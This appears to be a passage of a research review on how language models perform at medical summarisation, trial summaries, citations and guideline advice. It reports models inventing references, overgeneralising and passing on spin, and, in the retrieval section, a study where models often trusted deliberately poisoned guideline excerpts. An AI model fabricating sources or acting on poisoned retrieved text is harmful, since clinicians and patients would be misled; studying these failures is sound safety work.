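| Potential-harm score of 3 or more, clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Potential-harm score of 3 or more, plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The researchers set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the model's approval rate was not lower than the doctors' by more than a margin they had fixed in advance. A simple calculation from the approval rates gives a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 26 percentage points for the model's lead, so the model would have passed with any margin. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because the calculation treats every verdict as independent even though each of the twelve doctors judged many summaries. The model also scored higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone.

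Goldsmith and colleagues compared summaries of different patients' stays, whereas the San Francisco team compared two summaries of the same stay. Differences between the two groups of patients could therefore explain some of the gap, though a lead of 22 points over almost 1,300 stays would be hard to explain that way. According to Imperial College London, some of the model's summaries also contained incorrect information.

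### Why San Francisco and London disagree

The disagreement between the two studies probably comes more from their ratings of the doctors' summaries than of the models'. The London reviewers would have approved only 70% of the doctors' summaries, although these were the hospitals' own finished documents. In the Dutch study, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries, a difference of about 25 points. For the models' summaries, the difference was about 7 points, with 92% in London and 85.3% in the Netherlands. These comparisons are rough because the two studies asked different questions.

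The harm scores fit this explanation, though they also suggest that London's reviewers were stricter or used a different scale. If scores have an average m and a standard deviation s, the share of summaries that score t or more is

at most s² ÷ (s² + (t − m)²).

San Francisco's physicians averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.70, so no more than 7% of their summaries can have scored 3 or higher. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.98, which puts its limit at 17%. London's figures for the clinical summary alone were higher than these limits, at 45% for doctors and 26% for the model. A harsher scale in London could explain this, but if it applied equally to both, it would not by itself make the doctors score worse than the model. The doctors' figure also exceeds its limit by much more than the model's does.

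There are plausible reasons why the London doctors did worse. According to the first Imperial study, the job often falls to one clinician who has not seen all of the patient's care. The study recruited doctors for their experience of writing these summaries, but they were in their first two years after qualifying. The San Francisco summaries all came from hospital medicine, which specialises in inpatient care. Junior doctors may be easier for a model to match. Tung et al. (2024) found that GPT-4's discharge letters for urology patients in Singapore were as good as those of junior clinicians and contained no hallucinations.

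For a hospital deciding whether to change its practice, its own overworked doctors are the right comparison, because they write the summaries that patients get now. London's result may not apply there, since a hospital with careful summaries could lose quality by switching to a tool that improved on London's. It should first have reviewers score a sample of its own summaries. Drafts that are better than the doctors' can also still be unsafe, and about a quarter of GPT-4o mini's summaries scored 3 or more for potential harm. If the doctors wrote poor summaries because they had too little time, giving them more time might also help, but neither centre tested that.

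The prompt could explain much of the remaining difference. Clinicians in London helped design theirs, and the first study had already shown which notes to leave out and what local doctors wanted to see. The San Francisco researchers also developed their prompt on separate cases, but they suggest that asking for a fuller summary would have reduced omissions while making the summaries longer. Omissions caused most of the model's deficit there, so this change might have removed much of it. The prompt also had a large effect on omissions in the experiments by Asgari and colleagues.

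The choice of model is a less likely cause. GPT-4o mini is newer than GPT-4 Turbo, but OpenAI built it to be cheap, and it is generally weaker. Its summaries would be unlikely to be rated much safer without a better prompt or an easier comparison.

The results also depend on how the studies measured quality. The London study mainly measured whether doctors would approve a summary, while reviewers in the San Francisco study also had to list every error. The San Francisco reviewers rated the model's and doctors' summaries about equal in overall quality and had no clear preference, but they found 60% more errors in the model's. The difference in measurement can't explain the whole reversal between the studies, because the London reviewers also scored harmful omissions and mistakes.

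The short stays in London probably favoured the model. According to Yesil, the median stay there was 3.0 days, so at least half the patients stayed no longer than the shortest stays in the San Francisco study. A short record gives a model less to leave out, but it also makes the doctor's job easier, so it is unclear how much this affected the difference between them. Neither comparison is much evidence of how well a model would summarise a six-week stay under four teams. Imperial's first study included long stays, and some of those records exceeded GPT-4's limit of 128,000 tokens. The team had to split them into five overlapping parts and have GPT-4 remove the repetition before it could write a summary.

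Running both prompts on the same records, with the same reviewers and harm scale, would distinguish between most of these explanations. The reviewers could also score doctors' summaries from both centres to test directly whether London's were worse.

### Limits of retrospective comparisons

These studies compare uncorrected model drafts with summaries that doctors have finished. In a working hospital, a doctor would edit the draft first, which could remove many of its errors, though a doctor who trusted the draft too readily might leave them in. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) found that model drafts needed less editing than physicians' drafts to approach a set standard but contained more confabulations. A live system may also have to work from an incomplete record, because doctors are still adding notes on the day the patient leaves. Researchers have begun to study live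 use, and TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes one example, a ten-week Stanford pilot with 11 physicians.

Potential-harm scores are also predictions. A reviewer who gives a missing blood test a score of 3 is estimating what might happen if the family doctor never orders it, but the doctor may order it anyway. The researchers could in principle find out what happened to patients after their doctors' summaries went out, but not what would have happened with the model's summaries, which were never sent. To learn whether the model's drafts change readmissions or medication errors, a hospital would have to use them for some patients and not for others.

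Rare, severe errors are the hardest to study this way. One of the 100 model summaries in San Francisco scored 4 or more overall, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Even the London study, with 645 model summaries, is small for this purpose. If one model summary in 1,000 contained a potentially fatal error, there would be a 52% chance that the study included no such errors. At that rate, researchers would need to review about 3,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A hospital that issued 50,000 model summaries a year would produce about 50 of these errors.

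## Trial summaries compared with the trials

A clinical trial summary can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Suppose researchers randomly assign 4,000 men aged 50 to 65 who have had a heart attack to a new drug or a placebo, with 2,000 in each group. Over three years, 6% of the men on the drug have another heart attack, compared with 8% of those on placebo. Serious bleeding affects 3% of the men on the drug and 1% of those on placebo. A model summarizes the trial as "The drug cuts heart attacks by 25%." That figure is correct, but the summary omits the increase in serious bleeding, the absolute reduction of two percentage points, and the fact that the trial included only men aged 50 to 65 who had already had a heart attack.

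The figure is right, because 6% is a quarter less than 8%. But doctors would have to treat 50 of these men for three years to prevent one heart attack, and the drug would cause a serious bleed in one of the 50. The balance is worse for healthier people. If only 1% of them would otherwise have a heart attack, and the drug again prevents a quarter of those, doctors would have to treat 400 people to prevent one. If the drug adds as much bleeding as it did in the trial, it would cause a serious bleed in eight of the 400. A doctor who read only the summary would not know that the trial included no healthy people and no women.

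Checking the summary's numbers against the trial report would not reveal this problem, so some researchers study how models word their conclusions.

### Overgeneralisation

Overgeneralisation means stating a conclusion more broadly than the study warrants. Suppose a trial finds that "in men aged 50 to 65 who had already had a heart attack, the drug reduced further heart attacks over three years". Summarising this as "the drug prevents heart attacks" omits the group and the period and changes the past tense to the present, which turns the result into a claim about all patients.

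The report of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in young people with the disease. That sentence omits that the comparison was with placebo and that it lasted six months.

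The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science and psychology journals. Some also summarised 100 full articles on clinical studies. Two researchers coded a text's conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of these things:

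- described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "statins reduce heart attacks" (linguists call this a generic)
- put the result in the present tense
- recommended an action where the authors had only reported a result.

A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written them, and agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95). The table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts.

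| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

When simply asked for a summary, GPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made them broaden conclusions more often, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the models that received this instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, but they have not tested this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion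 by 76%. Many chat applications do not let users change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with NEJM Journal Watch, a service in which specialists summarise new research for other doctors. On the same 100 articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. Odds are the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion divided by the share without. If 30% of the specialists' summaries had one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice as many rather than five times. The odds ratios varied widely between models, at about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo (used through OpenAI's developer interface), 17 for GPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

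One objection is that summaries are meant to broaden findings to some extent. Doctors read trials to treat people who did not take part in them, and patients want to know what a result means now. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this, and their coding does not test whether the broader claim is true. In one of their examples, DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery kept the patients, the comparison and the outcome, and changed little more than "was associated" to "is associated". That change would mislead few doctors. In another, researchers reported that a procedure to restore blood flow to the leg was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called it "safe and effective", which is a stronger claim.

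The percentages therefore measure how often models broaden a conclusion, which is more often than they mislead. But the Journal Watch writers also had to tell doctors what a study meant, and their conclusions were not detectably more general than the articles'. Evidently, a summary can be useful without generalising as often as GPT-4o did.

General claims also mislead some readers more than others. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees to rate research conclusions worded in different ways. Laypeople thought the generic versions applied to more people, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings. A doctor may read "statins reduce heart attacks" with qualifications in mind that a patient would not add. The ratings suggest that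 newer models still treat generic wording as broad and well supported, but they do not show how often those models overgeneralise in summaries. The ten models in the 2025 test are all older than GPT-5.

### Spin in the original abstract

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results show. It usually starts with the trial's authors, so a model can pass it on by summarising their abstract faithfully. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, cite audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. Authors may leave out an unwelcome outcome, draw a conclusion that the statistics do not support, or extend a result to people they did not study, which is also overgeneralisation.

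One trial tested a technique added to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. Doctors found true cases of precancerous disease in 21.8% of women with the technique and 19.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstract instead gave the result for women with mildly abnormal smear tests, 14.4% with the technique and 11.4% without it, and described the increase as clinically meaningful. GPT-4o mini rated the likely benefit to patients at 7 out of 10 when given this abstract, and at 3 when given a version without the spin.

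In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 22 models rate treatments based on abstracts from 30 cancer trials, with and without spin. None of the trials had found a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome, the main measure that researchers choose in advance. An earlier team had rewritten each abstract without spin, hidden the treatment names and asked medical experts for ratings. Spin raised the experts' rating of the treatment's benefit by 0.71 points out of 10 and the models' by an average of 3.38. It shifted the ratings of all 22 models more than those of the experts.

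Some of that shift may be reasonable. The rewritten abstracts sometimes contain extra facts, such as death rates in a breast cancer trial, and a reader should respond to them. Models may also use more of the ten-point scale than people do. But the experts read the same pairs of abstracts, and these explanations are unlikely to account for a gap nearly five times as large.

The team then had the models rewrite the abstracts for readers at the level of a ten-year-old. Three models rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin. Simplifying an abstract therefore does not seem to remove its spin. However, the models that gave the ratings were susceptible to spin and no patients read the summaries, so the effect on real readers is unknown. The experiment also could not show whether the models added spin of their own.

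Models can often recognise spin when asked about it directly. In Yun's test, their average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Even the models that recognised spin well shifted their ratings more than the experts did. Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the average shift from 3.38 points to 1.14. The benefit was smaller on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin.

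Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, looked for spin indirectly. They asked models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome, first showing them only the abstract's conclusions and later the title and whole abstract. GPT-4o was right for 87% of trials from the conclusions alone and 93% from the title and whole abstract, compared with 92% and 97% for the reasoning model o1. For ten trials, o1 wrongly judged from the conclusions that the primary outcome had been met, but answered correctly from the fuller text. Six of the ten conclusions did not mention the primary outcome. Two of the ten were false alarms for spin, because the conclusions plainly stated which treatment did better but o1 did not identify it as the control.

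Koechli's results suggest that a model given the whole abstract and a precise question will usually correctly identify whether a trial succeeded. A request for a summary doesn't include that question, and a summary based mainly on the authors' conclusions could repeat their spin.

In an October 2026 paper, Ajdovec and colleagues tested models on one part of spin detection, which was recognising when authors report a different main outcome from the one they planned. The models had to decide whether pairs of planned and reported outcomes matched. The best combination of three models was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, compared with 79% for a program that always answered "different". Based on the published figures, the combination wrongly accepted about 7% of the mismatched pairs and rejected about 21% of the true matches. Smaller models that another team had trained specifically for the task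 did better, though on a somewhat easier set of pairs. About one in ten of the general models' explanations for their answers contained a hallucination. These general models were all small open models, well below GPT-4 in ability, so the results are weak evidence of what a GPT-4-class model could do.

### Factual accuracy in the Trial Files newsletter

*Trial Files* is a free newsletter from Toronto that sends doctors model-written summaries of three trials every two weeks. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, compared two prompts on 96 of the trial abstracts. The plain prompt contained only an instruction to summarise the abstract. The engineered prompt listed the elements to report, with an instruction to leave out any missing from the abstract. A reviewer then checked each element against the abstract.

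| Element reported correctly | Plain prompt | Engineered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Study phase | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Blinding (who knew which treatment patients got) | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |

The reviewer counted an element as correct only if it was present and accurate, so a summary that left out the sample size scored the same as one that got it wrong. The plain prompt did not name these details, and many of its failures were probably omissions. Naming the details worked much better here than a general request for accuracy did in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, although the two studies measured different things.

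Most of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5-type models, which are weaker than GPT-4. A single reviewer checked the summaries, and the models received only abstracts because the full articles were often behind paywalls. An abstract may leave out a harm that the article reports, so even an accurate summary of the abstract can omit it.

The newsletter moved to GPT-4o mini in February 2025. Zorcic and colleagues checked 30 summaries from September and October of that year and found one with a wrong sample size, two with a wrong comparator and one with a wrong primary outcome. They found no errors in the population, the treatment or the blinding. The reviewer, again working alone, did not count missing elements as errors this time, which may partly explain why these figures look much better than the earlier ones. With only 30 summaries, a count of zero is compatible with a true error rate of up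 to about 10%.

Neither check scored the size of the benefit, the uncertainty around it or the harms. A summary of the invented heart drug trial could get full marks on every element in the table and still end with "The drug cuts heart attacks by 25%." It could also state the population correctly and then generalise to everyone in its last line, so a 97.9% score for population is compatible with the high rates of overgeneralisation in the other study.

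In a survey, 42 of 43 newsletter subscribers agreed that the summaries were comprehensive and contained the key information. The group is small and probably enthusiastic, and omissions are as hard to spot in trial summaries as in discharge summaries. A clinician checks each summary before the newsletter goes out, which may catch some errors.

### GPT-4o and the authors of Cochrane reviews

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which bring together the trials on a medical question. Each review has a plain-language summary, but many of these are hard to read. For *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had GPT-4o write new summaries from the abstracts of 18 recent reviews. Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group assessed the new and published summaries in random order,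 without knowing which was which.

| Assessors' verdict | GPT-4o | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness (median, 1 to 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Readability (median, 1 to 10) | 10 | 8 |
| Level of detail (median, 1 to 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Good enough to submit with the review | 64% | 36% |
| Summarises the results sufficiently | 94% | 61% |
| Describes the limits of the evidence sufficiently | 64% | 36% |

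The last two rows come from a ten-item checklist that only the two Cochrane assessors used. Both were co-authors of the study and may have hoped GPT-4o would do well, but the blinding seems to have worked, since assessors correctly identified GPT-4o's work only 20% of the time.

The larger problem is that the assessors did not check every claim against the review. They rated how informative and readable a summary seemed and whether it followed Cochrane's guidance, so a summary with a wrong result could still score highly. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues based GPT-4o's prompt on the same guidance as the checklist, while the human authors may not have followed it closely. With some early versions of the prompt, GPT-4o invented content, left things out or changed the meaning. The team refined the prompt until these problems stopped in pilot tests, but a user with a hastily written prompt might still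 encounter them.

The study is good evidence that GPT-4o can write a clear draft in a required format, but weaker evidence that the draft is accurate. Even by the assessors' own standard, more than a third of GPT-4o's summaries failed to explain the limits of the evidence. Patients need that explanation to judge how far to trust a result.

### Invented references and retracted studies

Readers can catch some of these problems by opening the original study, but models sometimes cite studies that don't exist. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental health (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). GPT-4o invented 35 (20%) of the 176 references, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors such as a wrong year. It invented 6% of the references on depression but 28% to 29% of those on binge eating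 disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied less. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models are least reliable on facts that appear rarely in their training text. A working link doesn't show that a reference is real, because 21 of the 33 article identifiers attached to invented references led to real papers on unrelated subjects.

Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi turned off web search and asked three models for 100 references each on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. By contrast, *Trust, truth and transparency* (2026) reports that five of nine AI tools asked about surgery, including Grok 4, invented none. Access to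 web search probably explains much of the difference, though the questions differed too.

A real reference may also fail to support the sentence that cites it. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a system for checking this and applies it to answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. On average, GPT-4o made 5 to 7 cited claims per answer and GPT-5 made 19 to 36, depending on the citation style requested. A doctor would therefore have several times as many claims to check in GPT-5's answer. Both models produced the fewest supported claims when asked to cite articles by identification number alone.

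Invented references have begun to enter the medical literature. An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found that one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports a total of 4,046 fake references out of 97.1 million, which is still a tiny share. The timing of the rise makes it likely that language models wrote them, but the audit does not prove this.

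Journals retract papers that turn out to be fraudulent or seriously wrong, but a model's training data may include the paper and not the retraction notice. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without internet access on the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted.

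ChatGPT-4o did better in a test reported in *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It used retracted papers in 74 of 93 answers about stem cell research. More than 60% of those 74 answers mentioned the retraction, but more than a third gave no warning. The questions pointed directly at the retracted papers, so ordinary questions would probably lead to them much less often. The test also excluded clinical trials. The safest course is to look up each cited study's current record on the journal's site or in PubMed, the main index of medical papers.

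### What a trial summary must preserve

These studies point to six things that a summary should keep from the trial. The table applies them to the invented heart drug.

| Element | In the invented trial | What a reader could wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Men aged 50 to 65 with a previous heart attack | The drug is worth taking for healthy people |
| Comparator | Placebo | The drug is better than existing treatments |
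| Outcome | Another heart attack within three years | The drug lengthens life |
| Absolute effect | 6 in 100 instead of 8 in 100 | A quarter of patients avoid a heart attack |
| Uncertainty | A reduction of 0.4 to 3.6 in 100 (95% confidence interval) | The benefit is certain to be 2 in 100 |
| Harms | Serious bleeding in 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 100 | The drug has no serious risks |

All six fit into a short paragraph:

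> In men aged 50 to 65 who had already had a heart attack, 6 in 100 on the drug had another within three years, compared with 8 in 100 on placebo. The true reduction could be as small as 0.4 in 100 or as large as 3.6. Serious bleeding affected 3 in 100 men on the drug and 1 in 100 on placebo.

The *Trial Files* results suggest that a prompt should ask for each element by name. If the trial report omits one, the summary should state that it is missing. Otherwise, a reader may assume there were no harms because the summary doesn't mention any.

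## Clinical guideline advice and questions containing false information

A clinical guideline turns evidence from many trials into recommendations, such as which drug to try first and who should avoid it. A doctor who asks a model what a guideline recommends often does not give it the guideline's text. The model may then misstate the recommendation, apply it to a patient it does not suit, or base its answer on false information in the question.

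### Measuring agreement with a guideline

Researchers write short patient cases and take the right answer to each from a named edition of a guideline. The edition matters because recommendations change. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties with a raised risk of heart disease. In 2022, it made this a case-by-case decision. A model trained mostly on older text may still give the 2016 advice.

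Reviewers then score each answer for full, partial or no agreement. Suppose the question is what dose of apixaban to give the invented 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, who weighs 57 kilograms. "2.5 mg twice a day" agrees fully, and "5 mg twice a day" does not agree. "Apixaban, with the dose adjusted for her age and weight" agrees only partly, because the doctor still has to look up the dose. If 60 of a model's 100 answers agree fully, 25 partly and 15 not at all, its score could be 60% if partial agreement counts for nothing, 72.5% if it counts as half a point, or 85% if it counts as a full point.

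A model may answer correctly once and wrongly when the wording changes, so careful testers repeat their questions. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026) tested chatbots from OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on which scan a patient needed. The first questions gave only the case, and researchers repeated them a day later and in French. They also asked the chatbots to apply a named guideline, and in further rounds let them search the web or attached the full document. A model that succeeds only when the question names the guideline has probably learned the recommendation but does not apply it unprompted. If it needs the attached document to succeed, it probably has not learned the recommendation well enough.

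In an early test published in JAMA Oncology in 2023, researchers gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 26 descriptions of cancer, each worded four ways. They compared its treatment advice with the 2021 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. About a third of the advice departed from the guidelines, and 13 of the 104 answers contained a hallucinated treatment, according to *Navigating the unseen peril*. ChatGPT often mixed wrong treatments with right ones, which made the errors harder to spot. GPT-3.5 is weaker than any GPT-4-class model, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

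Newer chatbots still differ widely. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* (2026) compares four of them with expert consensus on 40 questions patients might ask about straightening teeth. An answer could have more than one of the faults in the table.

| Chatbot | Answers with a safety concern | Failed to send the patient for an examination | Pushed clear aligners too readily |
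|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 of 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude | 8 of 40 | 5 | 2 |
| Copilot | 17 of 40 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini | 25 of 40 | 15 | 21 |

The gap between ChatGPT and Claude could easily be due to chance, but the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is too large to be. The subject is narrow, and bad advice about braces is less dangerous than bad advice about blood thinners. Still, one chatbot's advice can worry specialists four times as often as another's, even when both seem equally fluent to a patient.

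### How retrieval works

Retrieval gives the model relevant guideline text along with the question, so that it does not have to rely on what it learned in training. A typical system works like this:

1. The developer collects guidelines and splits them into passages of a few hundred words.
2. A program converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
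3. When a doctor asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way and compares it with every passage.
4. The program adds the few best-matching passages to the request.
5. The model writes an answer from those passages, ideally with citations that the doctor can check.

A common way to compare a question q with a passage p is

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|),

where q · p means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the lists when treated as arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

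This score measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question. It does not measure whether the passage is current or fits the patient, so several kinds of error remain:

- **An outdated guideline.** The 2016 and 2022 recommendations on aspirin cover the same subject in similar words, so both will match a question about aspirin. The program may pick the old one unless the developer has removed it or filters by date.
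- **The wrong passage.** A question about apixaban for atrial fibrillation may bring up a passage about apixaban for a clot in the leg, which patients start at 10 mg twice a day.
- **A lost exception.** One passage may give the usual dose of 5 mg twice a day, while the next tells doctors to halve it for patients who meet two of three criteria: aged 80 or over, weighing 60 kilograms or less, or having a raised creatinine level, a sign of weak kidneys. If the model receives only the first passage, it will recommend a double dose for the 82-year-old and cite a genuine guideline for it.
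- **Two bodies that disagree.** US heart specialists diagnose high blood pressure from 130/80, while Britain's guideline body, NICE, uses 140/90 for readings taken in a clinic. A patient at 134/84 has the condition in Boston but not in Birmingham, and a model that receives both passages may follow one without mentioning the other.

Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, tested whether 21 models could recognise a faulty guideline passage. For each of 500 invented hospital patients, they showed the model a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one deliberate change, and asked it to choose the more trustworthy one. The models chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

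| Change to the excerpt | Altered copy chosen |
|---|---|
| Removed a drug safety warning | 61.7% |
| Changed a dose | 54.2% |
| Changed which patients it applies to | 49.9% |
| Reversed the recommendation | 44.2% |
| Added an invented citation | 39.3% |
| Marked the excerpt as archived | 11.9% |

The models did worst on missing warnings, perhaps because nothing in the text shows that a warning was deleted. They did well on old versions, but these were labelled, and an outdated passage with no date lacks that clue.

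The order of the excerpts affected the models' choices more than their content did. Based on the published accuracy figures, the models chose the first excerpt 82.3% of the time when it was genuine and 63.3% of the time when it was the altered copy. GPT-4o mini chose the first excerpt in 95.6% of cases. Three reasoning models were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the other 18 models, but even the best of the three was wrong more than half the time on missing warnings and doses.

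The 40.6% is good evidence that a hospital should not rely on the model to reject a bad passage, and should control what goes into the retrieval collection. It is not an error rate for retrieval, because a real system would seldom show a model a forgery next to the original, and the models in this test could not look anything up.

Checking answers against source passages seems to help when the passages are sound. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites a system whose hallucination rate fell from roughly 10% to 3% when its developers made web checks mandatory. The checks also made the system three to five times slower, which could deter doctors who want an answer during a consultation.

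### Medication reviews in NHS primary care

Knowing the guideline is only part of giving good advice. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b review the medicines of real patients in north-west England. OpenAI released this general-purpose model in August 2025 for anyone to download, and the researchers used it without retrieval. An experienced clinician then judged its advice for 277 patients, chosen to include many complicated cases.

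The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem with their medicines and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 who did not. But it correctly identified every problem for only 121 of the 206, and it also proposed the right action for only 71 of them, about a third of the 206. Including the 59 patients it correctly cleared, its review was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures and sorted them by cause.

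| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate because of an interaction with a painkiller, without first consulting a specialist about the risk of relapse |
| Followed the guideline but not the patient's needs | 49 | Advised restarting every heart medicine that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
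| Misunderstood how care works in practice | 30 | Treated 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril as a duplicate, when the patient needed both to make up 3.75 mg |
| Got a fact wrong | 25 | Stated that a brand of angina tablet contained the blood thinner clopidogrel |
| Proposed an unsafe way to make a change | 23 | Advised stopping a contraceptive before discussing a replacement |

By this count, 14% of the failures were factual and 86% were failures to fit advice to the patient and the circumstances. Normand and colleagues conclude that giving models more medical knowledge, through retrieval or extra training, will not fix the main problem.

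However, these proportions depend on how one sorts the cases. The overconfidence group includes nine patients for whom the model missed a specific safety concern. In several of these cases, it failed to notice that a patient on methotrexate lacked folic acid, which looks more like a gap in knowledge. Normand and colleagues also describe the 30 misunderstandings of British practice as a gap in the model's knowledge. Counting these nine cases and the 30 misunderstandings as factual failures would raise the factual share from 14% to 36%. Failures of judgement would still outnumber factual ones, but by less than two to one instead of six to one.

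The model made some of these errors despite direct instructions. It objected to the ramipril even though the prompt stated that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose. Other parts of the prompt probably made things worse. The model had to recommend specific actions and could suggest referral to a specialist only if it also stated what needed to happen, which may have encouraged some of the overconfidence. The model also received only coded records, without the free-text notes where a doctor might have explained why the 80-year-old's medicines had stopped.

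If retrieval had corrected all 25 factual errors without causing new ones, the share of fully correct reviews would have risen from 46.9% to 56% at most. This is consistent with an earlier test, cited by Normand and colleagues, in which retrieval moderately improved Claude models' performance on 2,000 patient records. A collection that also explained local prescribing habits might achieve more, but someone would first have to document those habits.

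The clinician judged that, if someone followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm, 43.5% mild harm and about 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, an instruction to stop a heart drug immediately, could cause severe harm. Changes to long-term medicines usually leave time to correct a mistake, so the same model might cause more harm in an emergency department.

The true results may be somewhat worse than the published ones. Only one clinician reviewed the cases, and they saw the model's answer before forming their own view. The model also reported a problem in 37% of repeat runs on patients for whom it had first reported none. In 95.7% of cases, the clinician agreed with the model's original verdict on whether the patient had a problem. The model would be expected to repeat its own verdict less often (87.8%), which suggests that its answers influenced the clinician.

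Medical training did not make up for a weaker model. On an automated scale from 0 to 1, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459, while MedGemma, a much smaller model that Google trained for medicine, scored 0.239. The general model that MedGemma is built on scored 0.196. The study does not show how well today's leading models would do, because the secure computer system that held the records could not run the largest ones.

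### Invented details in the question

The questions in all of these tests were sound, but doctors and patients also ask questions that contain mistakes. In a study published in Communications Medicine in August 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, wrote 300 patient cases, each with one made-up disease, sign or test, and gave them to six models. They counted a hallucination whenever a model accepted the made-up detail and elaborated on it, for instance by explaining how to treat a disease that does not exist.

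The models accepted false information in the questions in up to 83% of cases (Medical Economics, 2025). GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 53%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that adding a warning to the prompt that some of the information might be wrong cut errors nearly in half. This slightly overstates the effect across all six models, whose average rate fell from 66% to 44%, but GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half, to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no clear difference, although it reduced overgeneralisation in Peters and Chin-Yee's test of trial summaries.

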